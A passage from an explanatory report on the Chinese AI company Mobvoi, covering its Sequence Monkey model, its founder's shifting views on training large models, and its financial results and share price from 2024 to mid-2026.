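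Mobvoi went on selling the model. On 26 June, evidently in 2024, it offered OpenAI's customers a "one-click moving plan", with an interface compatible with OpenAI's, technical help and a subsidy of 200 million tokens, according to Moomoo's *出门问问为OpenAI API用户推出一键搬家计划*. OpenAI had just told developers in China that it would block their access. In the offer, Mobvoi described Sequence Monkey as self-developed. This is consistent with the employee's account, since Mobvoi could sell access to a model it had already trained.

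In early 2024, Li seemed to be reconsidering. When Liu and colleagues asked him what he would tell himself a year earlier, he answered, "Spend more time finding the soul of large models and products." He said many people in the industry had spent the first half of the large-model era busy and panicked, and now had to ask what they wanted to build, what would keep competitors out and how it would make money. Li Bojie, another founder in the same survey, had already started a company that helped people use existing models, because he expected that any model he trained would be worse than the best open one of the same size.

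By June 2025, Li Zhifei was describing large models as "not something we can afford to play with", a long way from his 2023 remark about going all in. Mobvoi's budget partly explains his view. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, which Mobvoi could have paid. But that figure left out the earlier research and experiments and the purchase of the chips, so a company starting from Mobvoi's position would have needed much more. Mobvoi would also have had little to gain from spending the money, since DeepSeek let others use V3 freely.

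Li said that agents, programs in which a model plans a task and carries out the steps using other software, had restored his belief in AGI, which suggests that he had lost some of it. As in 2023, he was selling what he was enthusiastic about, but this time Mobvoi did not need to train a model that could compete with OpenAI's.

### The company by late 2026

The figures below, in millions of yuan, come from Mobvoi's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

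| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 390.3 | 323.0 | 178.9 | 78.7 |
| AI software | 238.1 | 148.8 | 80.6 | 42.5 |
| AI hardware | 152.2 | 174.2 | 98.3 | 36.2 |
| Research and development | 136.9 | 77.7 | 38.0 | 27.0 |
| Loss | 721.5 | 68.9 | 2.9 | 49.6 |
| Adjusted loss | 210.3 | 57.5 | 1.4 | 44.7 |

Mobvoi's large loss for 2024 is misleading because it includes 480.5 million yuan for a change in the recorded value of shares that investors could have asked the company to buy back. This accounting charge ended with the listing. Mobvoi advertised a 90.5 percent reduction in its loss for 2025, but the adjusted loss, which excludes that charge, listing expenses and share-based pay, fell by 72.6 percent. That was still a real improvement, and the company almost broke even in the first half of 2025.

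Research spending in 2024 was higher than the 119 million yuan of 2022, but the total also covers watches and other software, so the accounts don't show whether training stopped early that year. Mobvoi cut research spending sharply in 2025, which it attributed to dropping inefficient projects and to agents taking over some of the work. It also reported that revenue per employee had risen by 22.5 percent while total revenue fell, which implies that the workforce had shrunk by about a third. Agents may account for some of that, but the company would have needed fewer people anyway after dropping projects.

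The recovery did not last, and revenue in the first half of 2026 was 56 percent lower than a year earlier. Mobvoi called this a deliberate change of direction, in which it sold off old hardware cheaply and spent less on older software. It also conceded that its dubbing and digital-presenter tools, two of the products Sequence Monkey was supposed to improve, had gradually lost their competitive advantage. The company now had about 138 full-time employees and was concentrating on its TicNote recorders and on CodeBanana, a platform launched in April 2026 on which employees and agents work on shared projects. Neither announcement mentions Sequence Monkey in its review of strategy.

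Investors had lost most of their money by then. Stock Analysis' *Mobvoi Income Statement* (2026) lists the shares at HK$0.67 on 21 January 2026, and its *Mobvoi Revenue* (2026) lists them at HK$0.475 on 29 April, one eighth of what buyers had paid in the listing two years earlier. At the end of June, Mobvoi's current assets exceeded its short-term debts by 153.1 million yuan, down from 200.7 million in December. If that surplus kept shrinking at the same rate, it would last a little over a year and a half.
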